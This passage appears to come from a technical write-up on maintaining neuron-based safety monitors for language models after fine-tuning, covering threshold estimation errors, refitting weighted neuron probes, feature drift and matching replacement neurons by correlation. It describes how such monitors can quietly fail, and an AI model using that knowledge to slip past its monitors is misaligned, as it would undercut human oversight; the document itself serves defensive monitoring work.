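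The bell-curve estimate is riskier, because many neurons are barely active on most texts and strongly active on a few. Suppose a neuron's score is 10 on 1% of harmless prompts and 0 on the rest, with a threshold of 6. If the 10 rises to 12.2, the neuron still flags 1% of harmless prompts, but the rate estimated with the bell-curve formula rises more than 400-fold. Counting the prompts above the threshold avoids this error.

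Realignment helps little when the monitor is a single neuron. Rescaling the neuron's activation has the same effect as moving the threshold, and a map that mixes in other neurons would make the probe harder to inspect. With a weighted group of ten neurons, the operator can refit the ten weights and the constant on stored labelled prompts. Describing inputs by their angles to anchors would also lose the neurons' individual meanings.

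If a neuron now responds to the wrong texts, a new threshold may not be enough. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues argue in *Feature Drift* that fine-tuning mostly reuses features the model has already learned, but activates them in different contexts or with different strengths. If the same is true of neurons, the operator should run the updated model on the passages that used to activate each neuron most, and on hard negatives from the monitor's current use. A malware neuron that now activates on a bank's ordinary security reports may need replacing.

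To find a replacement, the operator can compare the old neuron's activations on stored prompts with those of every neuron in the new model. Suppose the new model is the size of Llama-3.1-8B and there are 1,000 prompts. If activations followed bell curves, the best match among unrelated neurons would have a correlation of only about 0.15, so a correlation of 0.9 would be strong evidence of a real match. But two neurons that are each active on only one or two prompts can correlate strongly by chance, so the prompts have to include many examples of the harm being monitored.

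If no neuron matches, the operator has to repeat the original selection on the new model, then test the chosen neurons on labelled prompts that were not used to select them.
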